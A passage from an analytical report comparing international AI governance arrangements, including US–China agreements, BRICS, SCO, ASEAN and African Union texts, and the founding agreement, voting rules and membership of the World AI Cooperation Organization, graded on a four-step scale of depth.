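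The November 2024 precedent is narrower than Bessent's version. Xi and Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covers one kind of weapon and one decision, so it leaves less room for dispute. But it is still at step 1 and requires very little action to address the danger.

### The clauses compared

| Parties and date | Main words or subject | Depth | Recorded follow-up |
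|---|---|---|---|
| US–China, November 2024 | Humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons | Step 1 | Bessent claimed a wider understanding two years later |
| US–China, September 2026: dialogue | "exchange views on risks and benefits" | Step 1 | Leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen; no separate session reported |
| US–China, September 2026: channel | "establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents | Step 2, barely | In November, Bessent still spoke of setting it up |
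| US–China, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions, on the American account | Step 1 at most | No written text |
| Kazakhstan–China, proposed Digital Bridge | AI research, innovation, technology transfer and digital trade | No safety clause described | Still a proposal in July 2026 |

The entries fit the idea that clauses about specific risks appear mainly where both sides have frontier developers. The United States and China wrote about incidents and nuclear weapons. Kazakhstan, which has a supercomputer and national language models but no frontier developer, proposed a bridge for research and trade. The evidence is thin, because four of the five entries come from the United States and China, and the fifth is a proposal that China might still amend or decline.

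Other explanations are at least as plausible. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which explains the 2024 statement better than their AI companies do. Military rivalry may be just as important a reason for the incident channel, because an accidental intrusion is most dangerous between states that already expect attacks from each other. Britain also has a frontier AI developer, Google DeepMind, but the United States has less reason to worry that Britain would mistake an intrusion by a stray American AI agent for an act of war.

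A government can care about AI safety even if its bilateral declaration has no safety clause. Tokayev has called for more international cooperation on cybersecurity, deepfakes and digital fraud. His government may have left those subjects to WAICO and other forums, and used its bilateral talks with Beijing to ask for technology and trade.

A better test would look at pairs of states for which the two explanations lead to different predictions. Singapore and the United Kingdom, for example, both have institutes that test AI models, and neither expects an attack from the other. Precise testing clauses between such partners would suggest that expertise matters even without rivalry. A precise incident clause between two states with neither frontier developers nor testing institutes, such as Laos and Zambia, would count against both explanations.

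### What pairs do well

Two governments can agree quickly. The American and Chinese trade teams discussed AI a few days before the summit, and the leaders had a text by the end of it. By contrast, WAICO's first members signed a year after China proposed it in July 2025. The bilateral process was somewhat slower than this suggests, because the channel was still unfinished in November and the September text put off many questions that a treaty settles at the start.

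Two-party arrangements can also suit governments that reject larger ones. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen, Trump spoke against global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Yet the guardrails Trump announced the next day were for "the two of us". He was evidently willing to discuss with one rival what he would not accept from an international body. China's agreement with Washington deals with incidents, while the Kazakh proposal deals with technology transfer, which gives some support to the view that governments choose two-party arrangements so that they can fit the terms to each partner.

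Confidentiality is probably the strongest argument for an incident channel between two states. A useful warning may reveal a weakness that attackers could exploit before anyone repairs it. Suppose each government that receives a report has an independent 2 percent chance of leaking it. If one of the 29 states that signed the WAICO agreement in July sent a report to the other 28, the chance of at least one leak would be about 43 percent. A larger group could restrict the most sensitive reports to the states concerned, but it would then handle those reports much as a set of pairs would.

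### Where pairs fall short

Kazakhstan's position illustrates the problem of unequal bargaining. The Astana Times puts the combined revenue of the more than 2,000 technology companies at Astana Hub, the country's main technology park, at $4.9 billion. China's core AI industries are about 36 times that size, even though the Kazakh figure covers technology companies of all kinds. Kazakhstan is asking for technology transfer, and China has many other partners to choose from. If Kazakh officials wanted to test Chinese models before importing them, they would have little leverage to insist on it alone. Kazakhstan does have something to offer, including a planned data centre project of up to one gigawatt, but an investor in that project would also make demands.

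The Digital Bridge would also duplicate some of the work of WAICO, which aims to promote safe AI, support international collaboration and narrow the digital divide. Kazakhstan and China are both founders of WAICO, so their officials would be discussing AI cooperation in two places. Arrangements between the same two countries can also overlap. Washington and Beijing now have a dialogue, an incident channel, a promise of guardrails and a reported understanding on military AI, and they have not explained how these fit together.

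Two-party arrangements can also lapse when governments change or relations worsen. American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden, but it did not become a regular series, and in November 2026 Bessent was again presenting a "new dialogue". The current dialogue depends heavily on the two leaders' personal relationship, and Trump has about two years left in office. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington tightened its restrictions on AI chips days before the Shenzhen meeting and that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

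Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could accommodate. Chan also thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. An incident channel requires much less than a treaty. Trump and Xi could make it usable when they meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December by agreeing on a page that names an office on each side, defines an incident and sets a deadline for reporting one.

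## BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and regional bodies

Every BRICS member has to accept every line of a joint AI text, whereas two presidents can settle the wording of theirs between themselves. BRICS members range from China, which has frontier developers, to Ethiopia, which has none. Their leaders nevertheless adopted a statement on AI governance in July 2025 and promised in September 2026 to implement it. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the African Union also have AI texts. Nearly all of these texts are at step 1 on the four-step scale of depth, so a comparison has to look mainly at what members did after adopting them.

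### How a consensus text takes shape

The BRICS chair changes every year, with Brazil in 2025, India in 2026 and China in 2027. The chair circulates a draft, officials from the other members propose changes, and a clause stays in if nobody objects. The members do not vote. The chair has some influence over the topics and the initial wording, but every other member has a veto.

The veto matters more as the group grows. BRICS had five members until the end of 2023. Jiang (2026), in *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective*, a Fudan University report, counts eleven, including Saudi Arabia, which some other lists leave out. Suppose each member has an independent 10 percent chance of objecting to a particular clause. With five members, the clause survives 59 percent of the time, and with eleven, about 31 percent. Real objections are not independent, and a government may drop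 one in return for a concession elsewhere, but a demanding clause is still harder to keep in a larger group.

Negotiators can keep a subject in a text even when they disagree about it, and India did this in several ways when it hosted the BRICS foreign ministers in May 2026. The war involving Iran had divided the members, and Defence24's *BRICS summit reveals fault lines over Middle East* (2026) reported that the ministers produced no joint declaration. India instead issued the *Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers’ Meeting* (2026) in its own name as chair. The document recorded "differing views among some members" on the Middle East and listed points that various governments had made. Footnotes to the paragraphs on Gaza's political status and on Red Sea shipping noted that an unnamed member had reservations.

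Another device is to name only the governments that support a point. All the ministers backed reform of the UN Security Council, but only China and Russia, as permanent members, affirmed Brazil's and India's hopes for a greater role at the UN. Diplomats also signal approval through their choice of verb, using "welcome" for what they approve of and "take note of" for what they are only willing to record, such as India's proposed alliance to protect big cats.

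Sudhakar Dalela, the Indian official who briefed reporters, said that members had found common ground on almost all matters, according to News On AIR (2026), India's public radio news service. No member attached a reservation to the AI paragraph, which supports his claim but is weak evidence that members agree on AI safety. A government has little reason to dispute a paragraph that places no obligations on it, especially when the same negotiators are arguing about a war.

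### What the leaders agreed in Rio

The longest BRICS text on AI governance is the BRICS Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence, adopted under Brazil's chairmanship at the Rio de Janeiro summit in July 2025. *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance* (Sun, 2025), published by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, called it the group's first leader-level consensus document on AI governance. Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba, which are BRICS partner countries rather than members, also endorsed it, as D'Auria reported for Brazil's BRICS presidency. The statement has 21 headed paragraphs on topics ranging from copyright to schools, and only one heading mentions safety.

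The leaders placed the United Nations at the centre of global AI governance and wrote that countries must avoid fragmentation and duplication "at all costs". They worried that a growing number of initiatives would deepen inequalities between countries. They also recognised "complementary roles" for regional and other frameworks, which left room for almost any new body that claims to support the UN. China proposed WAICO in the same month.

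The leaders supported every country's right to set its own AI rules within its jurisdiction. In the next paragraph, they stressed the importance of avoiding regulatory fragmentation. These aims conflict, because if each of the eleven countries writes its own rules, the rules will probably differ. The leaders did not explain how to reconcile the two. This is common in consensus drafting, because adding a second clause is often easier than settling a disagreement about the first.

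The leaders gave much more attention to access than to risk. They declared that all countries have the right to benefit from, develop and use AI, whatever their stage of development. They called for cooperation on access to AI technology and "critical components", which presumably include chips, and for the removal of barriers to research funding. They encouraged open-source development, partly so that outside researchers could examine and audit AI systems. They also insisted that nobody should use technical standards to keep smaller companies or developing economies out of the market. That last clause could cause difficulty for a future safety rule, because a small developer in Brazil or Egypt might see an expensive pre-release test as a market barrier even if it protected the public.

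The leaders named mostly familiar risks: fraud, computer attacks, data manipulation, realistic fake content, biased systems and lost jobs. They also worried that relying too much on AI may make people worse at thinking for themselves. Countries are to address immediate and long-term risks "in accordance with national policies and security considerations", so each government decides how seriously to take them. The leaders promised to keep "ultimate authority and oversight" with humans. But their paragraph on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work, was mainly about ownership. They warned that AGI in the hands of a few actors could worsen inequality and create new technological dependence, and said nothing there about systems that their operators cannot control. The guidelines exclude all military uses.

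The most demanding safety clause is probably the one on bias, where the leaders wrote that "we need" robust tools and independent audit mechanisms. The statement stays at step 1 because the leaders did not choose an auditor, a test or a pass mark, and a member could cite almost any domestic review as its audit mechanism. An auditor who checked every large model for discrimination would take BRICS to step 3 or beyond. The statement also has no deadline and no office responsible for carrying it out. The leaders said only that they would coordinate their positions in international forums and remain open to revising the guidelines.

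### From Rio to New Delhi

BRICS leaders met again in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September 2026. Unlike the foreign ministers in May, they agreed on a joint declaration, which they adopted on the first day. They described AI as an "immense opportunity" for growth and sustainable development and committed themselves to implementing the Rio statement. In the main sentence, quoted in Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026), they said that cooperation on AI safety, energy efficiency, scientific use, trustworthy technology, economic growth, risk mitigation and wider access to AI resources would be essential for a fair and prosperous future, especially in the Global South.

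The foreign ministers had used the same sentence four months earlier, and the leaders changed only "They further noted" to "We further note". The ministers had also already promised to implement the Rio statement. Reopening agreed wording invites every member to propose changes, so India had good reason to keep the paragraph intact. As a result, the leaders' summit added nothing to the central AI text, although 29 states had signed the WAICO agreement in the meantime.

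The declaration also covers AI in electricity grids, manufacturing, finance, health and education, according to The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026). According to The Tribune's summary, the leaders called for the "safe, ethical and human-centred" use of AI in education and for fair payment to the owners of works that developers use to train AI. The declaration is therefore broader than the Rio statement in some respects, but The Tribune reports no common test and no duty to disclose an AI accident.

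At the same summit, President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa asked for much more. He proposed that BRICS set up an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI. According to Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026), he wanted mandatory reporting of serious incidents, stronger safeguards as AI systems become more capable, and principles of meaningful human control. He also called for investment in "sovereign AI capacity" for developing economies.

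Mandatory incident reporting would be at step 2. Independent evaluation could reach step 3 or 4, depending on whether the evaluators used common tests and could insist on examining a model. South Africa's plan was also sensible because it offered poorer members something in return for accepting new duties. But neither Mint nor The Tribune lists the mechanism among the points the leaders adopted.

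Timing is probably one reason, since officials negotiate a declaration before the leaders speak and a proposal in a leader's speech usually comes too late for that year's text. Another may be that most of the burden would fall on China's developers. South Africa could propose the plan again during China's year as chair, and the Chinese draft would then show whether timing was the main obstacle.

### India and China in the same paragraph

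The leaders congratulated India on holding the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. They also acknowledged the World AI Conference in Shanghai and its contribution to international cooperation. "Congratulated" is slightly warmer than "acknowledged", but this may be a courtesy to India as the leaders' host.

Indian officials seem to have drafted the main BRICS sentence from the themes of their own AI summit, since access, trustworthiness and energy efficiency appear in both. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), India's summit declaration had seven pillars, one of them on the trustworthiness and energy efficiency of AI systems. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) also includes broader access for social empowerment.

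India supplied most of the substance, and China contributed a recognisable slogan to the clause about its own conference in Shanghai. The leaders credited the conference with strengthening cooperation on AI "for good and for all", and Jiang lists a 2024 Chinese capacity-building plan with those words in its title.

The balance suggests that neither country could make its own event the main BRICS forum on AI, or perhaps that neither tried very hard. Jiang writes that India uses BRICS to promote cooperation among developing countries while staying wary of dominant technological powers from either East or West. A government with that outlook would hardly want to endorse a Chinese-led process as the group's common one. But BRICS members often thank one another for holding events, and this courtesy explains much of the same evidence. In May, the ministers praised the climate conferences hosted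 by Brazil, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates and expressed support for Ethiopia's future one, with no sign of a contest among the four.

WAICO would be a better test because India would have to join or decline, whereas a conference only needs a polite mention. Press accounts of the declaration's AI passages mention the Shanghai conference but not WAICO. India may have kept WAICO out of the declaration, or, just as likely, nobody wanted to reopen a paragraph that ministers had agreed before WAICO's founding agreement was signed.

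### What implementation has meant so far

The best-documented BRICS work on AI began before the Rio statement. Jiang reports that the China-BRICS Artificial Intelligence Development and Cooperation Center started in July 2024. In January 2025, it opened a platform that helps companies find partners, transfers technology and trains people. A separate BRICS network of research institutes on future communications technology set up an AI research group to work on algorithms, standards and applications. These bodies could later support common tests, but in Jiang's account they work mainly on developing and using AI.

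In the Rio statement, BRICS leaders said they would help put the UN's AI dialogue and scientific panel into operation, and both have since been set up. Many other governments also supported them, so BRICS can claim only part of the credit.

The most practical cooperation is in financial cybersecurity. The Tribune describes a BRICS Rapid Information Security Channel, annual cyber exercises and a working group that assesses the opportunities and risks of new technologies for emerging economies. Mint also mentions exchanges between members' computer emergency response teams. Members already share information about some threats, which would count as step 2 if the arrangements required them to report AI incidents. The arrangements appear to cover AI only where it affects a bank or a network. South Africa's reporting duty might be cheaper and easier to introduce through them than through a new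 body.

China made the largest new offers at the summit. According to *China preia inițiativa în domeniul inteligenței artificiale în BRICS*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, Xi said that China would take the lead in creating a BRICS open-source AI community and support cooperation on large language models. He also offered seminars, training courses and help with a cloud platform for the group's digital economy. These plans would directly support the access clauses of the Rio statement. But the newspaper noted that Xi did not address the debate about AI safety, in a week when a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic said that many people in the industry thought AI could kill all humanity by the end of the decade.

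Xi's offers depend on China's decisions, so they are weak evidence of whether the other members are ready to act together. A joint project is a better guide to the usual pace. In Rio, the leaders welcomed discussion of a feasibility study for submarine cables linking BRICS countries. Fourteen months later, a task force had finished a brief on the requirements, but officials still had to propose the next steps for the study. The start-up fund announced in New Delhi is at an even earlier stage. Abrar (2026) wrote in *Brics bets on AI, startups as India pushes innovation-led growth agenda* that it "remains conceptual". A common test of AI models would probably take longer than these uncontroversial projects because it would also raise disputes about trade secrets and national security.

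Differences between the members' domestic rules are another obstacle. In Jiang's table of regulatory documents, only five of the eleven members have an entry for algorithm or application standards: China, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Brazil relies more on binding data protection law, while India usually starts with guidance and lets companies test new systems under supervision. Jiang warns that these differences make it harder for members to recognise one another's rules.

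Brazil may be South Africa's most natural partner on incident reporting. Jiang describes a 2024 rule that requires high-risk incidents, such as data breaches and algorithmic bias, to be reported immediately to the Brazilian data protection authority. But the authority is mainly concerned with personal data, so the rule may not cover a model that attacks a computer network without exposing anyone's records. Brazil and South Africa would also have to agree on which incidents count as serious, a question the United States and China left open for their own incident channel.

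### The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation

The SCO's ten members are China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Iran, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. It has a charter and a permanent secretariat in Beijing, but its AI commitments are not necessarily firmer than those of BRICS. Under the charter, members normally take decisions by consensus, and the charter does not make every later declaration legally binding.

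In the Tianjin Declaration of September 2025, SCO leaders stressed that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and said they would work together to prevent risks and make AI safer and more reliable. In Chengdu that June, officials had already agreed on a roadmap for AI cooperation, and Xi offered to build an AI application centre with the other members. The declaration's priorities are much the same as those of the Rio statement, and it is also at step 1.

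India's position also makes ambitious SCO texts difficult. In June 2025, it refused to sign a joint statement of SCO defence ministers over how the text dealt with terrorism. SCO declarations also name the members that support China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, leaving India out. Naming only the supporters allows the group to publish a text despite a lasting disagreement. This approach would work for an AI training programme, which some members can join and others ignore, but much less well for a safety rule meant to cover every member with advanced models.

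### Southeast Asia

ASEAN also works by consensus, but its officials have addressed companies directly and in more detail. In February 2024, its digital ministers endorsed the voluntary *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, which has seven principles, including safety, transparency and accountability. Companies that follow it decide how closely people should supervise a system based on how likely it is to cause harm and how severe that harm could be. A bank might let a program sort customer questions by itself but require an employee to approve each loan refusal. The guide includes a template for assessing these risks.

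Singapore's earlier framework for companies heavily influenced the guide. Borrowing from an existing framework is one way to reach consensus faster, because the other members could amend a tested document instead of writing a new one. It also means that a city-state with many technical specialists wrote much of the advice for countries that have far fewer.

In January 2025, ASEAN added a supplement on generative AI to its AI guide. It deals with false output, deepfakes, leaks of confidential information and embedded bias. Its recommendations include incident reporting, independent testing, labels that show where content came from, and research on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. These subjects are close to those of frontier AI safety, but the supplement does not commit any government to require the measures, so it is still at step 1. The risk template in the original guide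 could support common standards if several regulators adopted it.

ASEAN's leaders backed an AI Safety Network in October 2025, during Malaysia's year as chair. A network could be more useful than a third guide, since Singapore's testing institute could share its methods with the region. If the institute found that a popular model gave dangerous medical advice in Malay or Indonesian, it could warn regulators in Malaysia and Indonesia, who might never have found the problem through tests in English. Regular exchanges of this kind would bring ASEAN to step 2. The network will need specialists to carry them out, and its members differ greatly in how many they can spare.

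### Africa and the Gulf

The African Union's ministers endorsed a *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in July 2024, with a plan for 2025 to 2030. It asks member states to build skills, infrastructure and national AI policies while reducing risks to rights, cultures and security. African Union ministers can decide by a two-thirds majority if they cannot reach consensus, so one reluctant government has less power to block a decision than it would in BRICS. But the strategy is not binding, and a majority cannot make a government hire AI specialists or pay for data centres.

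The African Union adopted a convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, but it came into force only in 2023, after the fifteenth ratification. If a treaty on generative AI took that long, hardly anyone would still be using the systems it was written for. This is a reasonable argument for starting with a strategy rather than a treaty, at least if governments follow it with rules of their own.

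African governments met again in Kigali in April 2025 and issued a declaration on AI. Its best-known item is a proposed $60 billion fund for AI infrastructure, companies, research and skills. The $60 billion is a target to be raised from public, private and charitable sources, not an existing budget. The declaration also supports ethical and trustworthy AI but sets no common test for it, so it stays at step 1 regardless of how much money donors supply.

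National authorities produce much of the practical guidance in the Gulf. Jiang lists ethics guidelines, a charter and a deepfake guide from the United Arab Emirates. Saudi Arabia has guidelines on ethics, deepfakes and the use of generative AI, as well as a state data and AI authority with three specialised bodies. Egypt, another Arab member of BRICS, has published several guidelines on responsible and generative AI. These documents cover similar subjects, so regional officials could fairly easily combine them into a joint standard. For now, the overlap shows a shared interest, and a company in Dubai takes its instructions from the Emirati authorities.

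| Text or body | Legal force | Money or staff | Safety content | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRICS Rio statement, 2025 | Political statement | No office responsible for it | Misuse, bias, fake content, human oversight | Step 1 |
| BRICS New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Political statement | Existing working groups | General call for safe and reliable AI | Step 1 |
| SCO Tianjin Declaration, 2025 | Political statement by a treaty organisation | Existing secretariat | General promise to prevent risks | Step 1 |
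| ASEAN guide, 2024, and supplement, 2025 | Voluntary guidance | Companies apply them | Risk assessment, testing, incident reporting | Step 1, with material for step 3 |
| ASEAN AI Safety Network | Leaders' declaration | Depends on members' specialists | Cooperation on AI safety | Step 2 if regular exchanges begin |
| African Union strategy, 2024 | Policy framework | African Union institutions and national governments | Risks to rights, cultures and security | Step 1 |
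| Kigali declaration, 2025 | Political declaration | Proposed $60 billion fund | Ethical and trustworthy AI | Step 1 |
| Gulf guidance | Mostly voluntary national guidance | National authorities | Ethics, deepfakes, generative AI | No joint commitment to grade |

### Whether principles lead anywhere

One criticism of these bodies is that they restate principles their members had already accepted. Few governments publicly oppose trustworthy AI, so another declaration in favour of it doesn't change what a developer has to do. The repeated sentence in the BRICS texts is good evidence for this criticism, as is the promise to implement the Rio statement, which the ministers made in May and the leaders repeated in September without specifying a first task.

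Defenders of the regional bodies can reply, with some force, that governments need a shared vocabulary and trained officials before they can agree on tests. According to Jiang, only about 55 percent of Ethiopians had electricity in 2022, and about a quarter of the population used the internet, compared with nearly everyone in the United Arab Emirates. A ministry in Addis Ababa might sign a demanding testing agreement and then have nobody to interpret the results. Incident reports are also not much use without common definitions. Even well-resourced regulators have trouble comparing incidents if one counts every false answer and another counts only physical harm.

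However, if principles and training are preparation, later texts should be more specific. ASEAN's record fits this fairly well. In about twenty months, it went from general guidance to advice on generative AI and then to a network intended to bring safety specialists together. BRICS produced a long statement in 2025 but a shorter, vaguer AI paragraph in 2026. Its technical work on finance and communications may still lead to something better, but the leaders' texts do not yet show it.

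The reply also applies poorly to China, which will write the first draft as BRICS chair in 2027. Chinese officials already have detailed standards and experience in making developers follow them, as TC260's work shows, so China can propose a common incident form or a release test without years of regional training first.

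## The World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO's founders gave it a permanent secretariat, a regular budget and a council that can outvote a member. BRICS, by contrast, has no office to carry out its AI statement, and any member can remove a line by objecting to it. But WAICO's founding agreement contains almost no safety duties, so how deeply its members cooperate will depend on what the council decides later. It may also depend on which founders ratify first, because the council could start work with only three members.

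### From proposal to signature

China proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping took the idea to the APEC summit in South Korea in November. Russian President Vladimir Putin backed it in talks with Xi in February 2026, according to the Russian news agency Interfax (2026). In June, officials in Beijing announced that they were speeding up preparations. CGTN (2026) reported that one of their reasons was the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide.

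Early reports of the likely membership varied. The Russian regional site 72news (2026) wrote that China had invited 24 states to be founders, while the Kazakh news agency Kazinform (2026) wrote shortly before the signing that the initiative already united up to 50. The larger figure may include governments that only attended preparatory talks. Before the ceremony, no government had formally announced that it would join, according to a Reuters report carried by HuffPost Greece (2026), so the gap between 50 and 29 does not show how many declined.

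The legal news site Zakon.kz (2026) reported that Kazakhstan's draft decision was open for public comment until 15 July, which turned out to be the day before the signing. By then, comments from Kazakh citizens could hardly have changed a text that 28 other governments were about to sign.

### Who signed

China's foreign ministry named only six of the 29 signatories, including China, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026) published all 29 names. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* gives the same list in English, but this is weak confirmation because the site is best known for covering cars and may have copied the list. The Kazakh technology site Profit.kz (2026) instead counted Qatar and Egypt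 among the signatories. Whether Qatar signed matters more than whether Egypt did, because Qatar has joined Pax Silica and would belong to both groups if it had signed.

RIA's list is probably the right one. It contains the ten African and twelve Asian states that Reuters counted, the six others that Reuters named, and Nicaragua, the 29th state. With Egypt and Qatar, there would have been eleven African and thirteen Asian signatories.

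Eight more states signed at the end of July, according to a notice reposted in Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
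| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

These names account for 37 of the 38 founders that China's foreign ministry counted in November. The remaining founder could be Egypt or Qatar but not both, so Profit.kz must be wrong about at least one of them. India is not among the 37.

### Purposes and functions

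WAICO has four purposes under Article 2 of its agreement, according to an analysis by Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece. They are to develop human-centred AI that is available to all, create a fair and non-discriminatory environment for international cooperation, narrow the AI divide, and address AI risks collectively while promoting safe and trustworthy AI.

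Article 3 sets out six functions to serve these purposes and restricts the organisation to civilian AI. WAICO is to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, strengthen capacity-building, support joint research and open-source development, promote global governance in line with the UN's work, and cooperate with other international organisations. The function most relevant to safety is to "align and coordinate" members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

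WAICO could match countries with AI suppliers. If a health ministry in Zambia wanted a model that reads chest X-rays, WAICO could introduce it to a Chinese or Russian supplier. WAICO could also help countries align their standards. If Kenya and Malaysia both required labels on AI-generated video, a shared specification would let a company use the same label in both countries.

The two functions could also work together if the matching service listed only models that had passed an agreed test. Magliveras's account does not require this. A service that listed untested models would match equally well and be quicker to set up.

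### The council and its votes

Article 5 creates two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council makes decisions under Article 6, and its annual plenary session elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The Council may also set up subsidiary bodies, so it could create a testing committee without amending the treaty. Magliveras found no details of the chairperson's powers and expects the rules of procedure to define them.

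Under Article 7, at least two-thirds of all members must attend a plenary session, and the Council first tries to decide by consensus. If consensus "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. With 38 members, the quorum is 26. If exactly 26 attend and all of them vote, 18 votes carry a decision, which is fewer than half of the membership.

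| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends | Votes needed if every member attends | Votes that can block if every member attends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras's figures are slightly wrong. He writes that 13 votes would be enough with 29 members, but 13 out of a quorum of 20 is 65 percent, so the rule requires 14. He also writes that one vote could carry a decision with three members, but one vote is only half of a quorum of two. Both members present would have to agree, unless one abstained and the rules of procedure did not count abstentions as votes.

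If abstentions do not count, the threshold can also fall in a larger Council. If 26 of the 38 members attended and eight abstained, 12 of the remaining 18 votes would carry the decision, less than a third of the membership.

The fallback to a vote makes clauses much easier to adopt than under BRICS's consensus rule. If each of 38 members had an independent 10 percent chance of objecting to a clause, the clause would pass under strict consensus less than 2 percent of the time. In a vote of all 38, it would almost never attract the 13 objections needed to defeat it. A demanding clause would meet more resistance, but its supporters could still pass it over the objections of a few members.

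According to Magliveras, China has no veto. If every member voted, China would need 12 other members to join it in blocking a proposal, and the 13 African founders listed above could block one without China. South Africa could therefore bring its BRICS proposal for incident reporting and independent evaluation to WAICO without first getting China's consent.

Formal equality has limits, though, because most of the members' advanced AI developers are in China. A release test adopted despite China's objection would be of little use if Beijing did not apply it. The other members could try to penalize refusal by agreeing not to buy untested models, but they would have to enforce that agreement at home and might have no affordable alternative.

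### Money, membership and exit

Under Article 9, members' annual contributions partly fund the organization. The Council is to set them according to each state's contribution class in the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency for international mail, and may consider level of development and ability to pay. The UPU has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. Magliveras saw no obvious reason for using the UPU's classes. One attraction may be that almost every state already has one, so the founders could avoid bargaining over a new scale.

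If China paid 50 units, ten other members paid 5 each and the remaining 27 paid 1 each, China would supply about 39 percent of the regular budget but hold one of 38 votes. The real contribution classes may differ, but a large contributor can have more influence than its single vote gives it, because the secretariat would have to cut staff if that member stopped paying.

WAICO can also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, provided the Council approves the contributions and they do not distort the organisation's purposes. It may also earn revenue from joint projects. These sources could help a new body grow beyond what its members' dues would support, but accepting company money would allow an AI developer to help fund an organisation that coordinates the standards for its products. The safeguard is the Council's approval, but some of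 the governments voting on a gift might benefit from the project it paid for.

Article 10 opens membership to all states. The Council has to approve applications, but there are no entry criteria, such as passing an AI law or accepting a test. This is nearly the opposite of the gradual admission that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described. Raising WAICO's standards later would require the votes of states that joined without having to meet any.

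Article 17 allows a member to leave after giving at least one year's written notice, but the member must still pay any contributions it owes. The notice period gives the secretariat some time to adjust its budget but does little to deter members from leaving.

### Whether the agreement is in force

The agreement enters into force after three ratifications, under Article 15. That is less than a tenth of the founders, and fewer than the fifteen ratifications that the African Union's cybersecurity convention needed. China was the first to approve the agreement, on 6 November. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026) reported that three days later, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, still described the organisation as in preparation.

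Russia's government then accepted the agreement by decree and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China, the Russian news site Vesti.ru reported on 18 November. China is the depositary, which means it keeps the original text and records ratifications. The Russian accounting site Klerk.ru (2026) reported that the agreement would take effect on 26 November, but it gave the same date for Russian decree No. 1532 and probably confused the two. Russian government decrees commonly take effect seven days after publication, which would fit a decree published on 18 November.

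China's approval and Russia's later decree are not enough to bring the treaty into force. No other founder is known to have approved it, so it was probably not yet in force at the end of November, even though Xi had announced the organisation's establishment in July. A third state may have ratified it without publicity, and the depositary could settle the question by publishing a dated list of ratifications.

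If the Council does start with three members, any two can form a quorum and take decisions, and founders that have only signed will presumably have no vote. If the third member were Laos, for example, China and Russia could meet without it and adopt the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the scale of contributions for an organisation that 38 states had signed up to. Magliveras warns that WAICO could in effect become a bilateral arrangement, and his arithmetical error does not affect that point. The same rule would also let Russia and Laos outvote China.

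The first members could avoid most of this problem by adopting only temporary rules and reviewing them after, say, twenty states have ratified. China has a good reason to agree, since other founders may hesitate to ratify if two governments have already written the main rules.

### How much safety the agreement requires

The agreement is at step 1 on the four-step scale of depth. The founders gave WAICO the purpose of addressing risks and the function of aligning rules, but Magliveras describes no duty for members to report incidents, run common tests or admit inspectors. The clearest obligation in his account is financial, and a state could pay its contribution and attend the annual session without changing how its developers release models.

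He does raise the possibility that WAICO could produce binding principles or guidelines without a new treaty, which could take it well beyond step 1. But his account of Article 7 covers how the Council makes decisions, and he does not identify an article that obliges members to carry out its decisions on AI safety. The institution allows for binding rules, but its founders did not commit to them. Such rules remain a possibility until the Council adopts one and members treat it as binding.

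The restriction to civilian uses could also cause difficulty, because the same model can write code for a hospital and find weaknesses in a foreign military network. The Council might test only the civilian version, but it would need to decide what to do if both versions have the same weights.

### What the organisation is for

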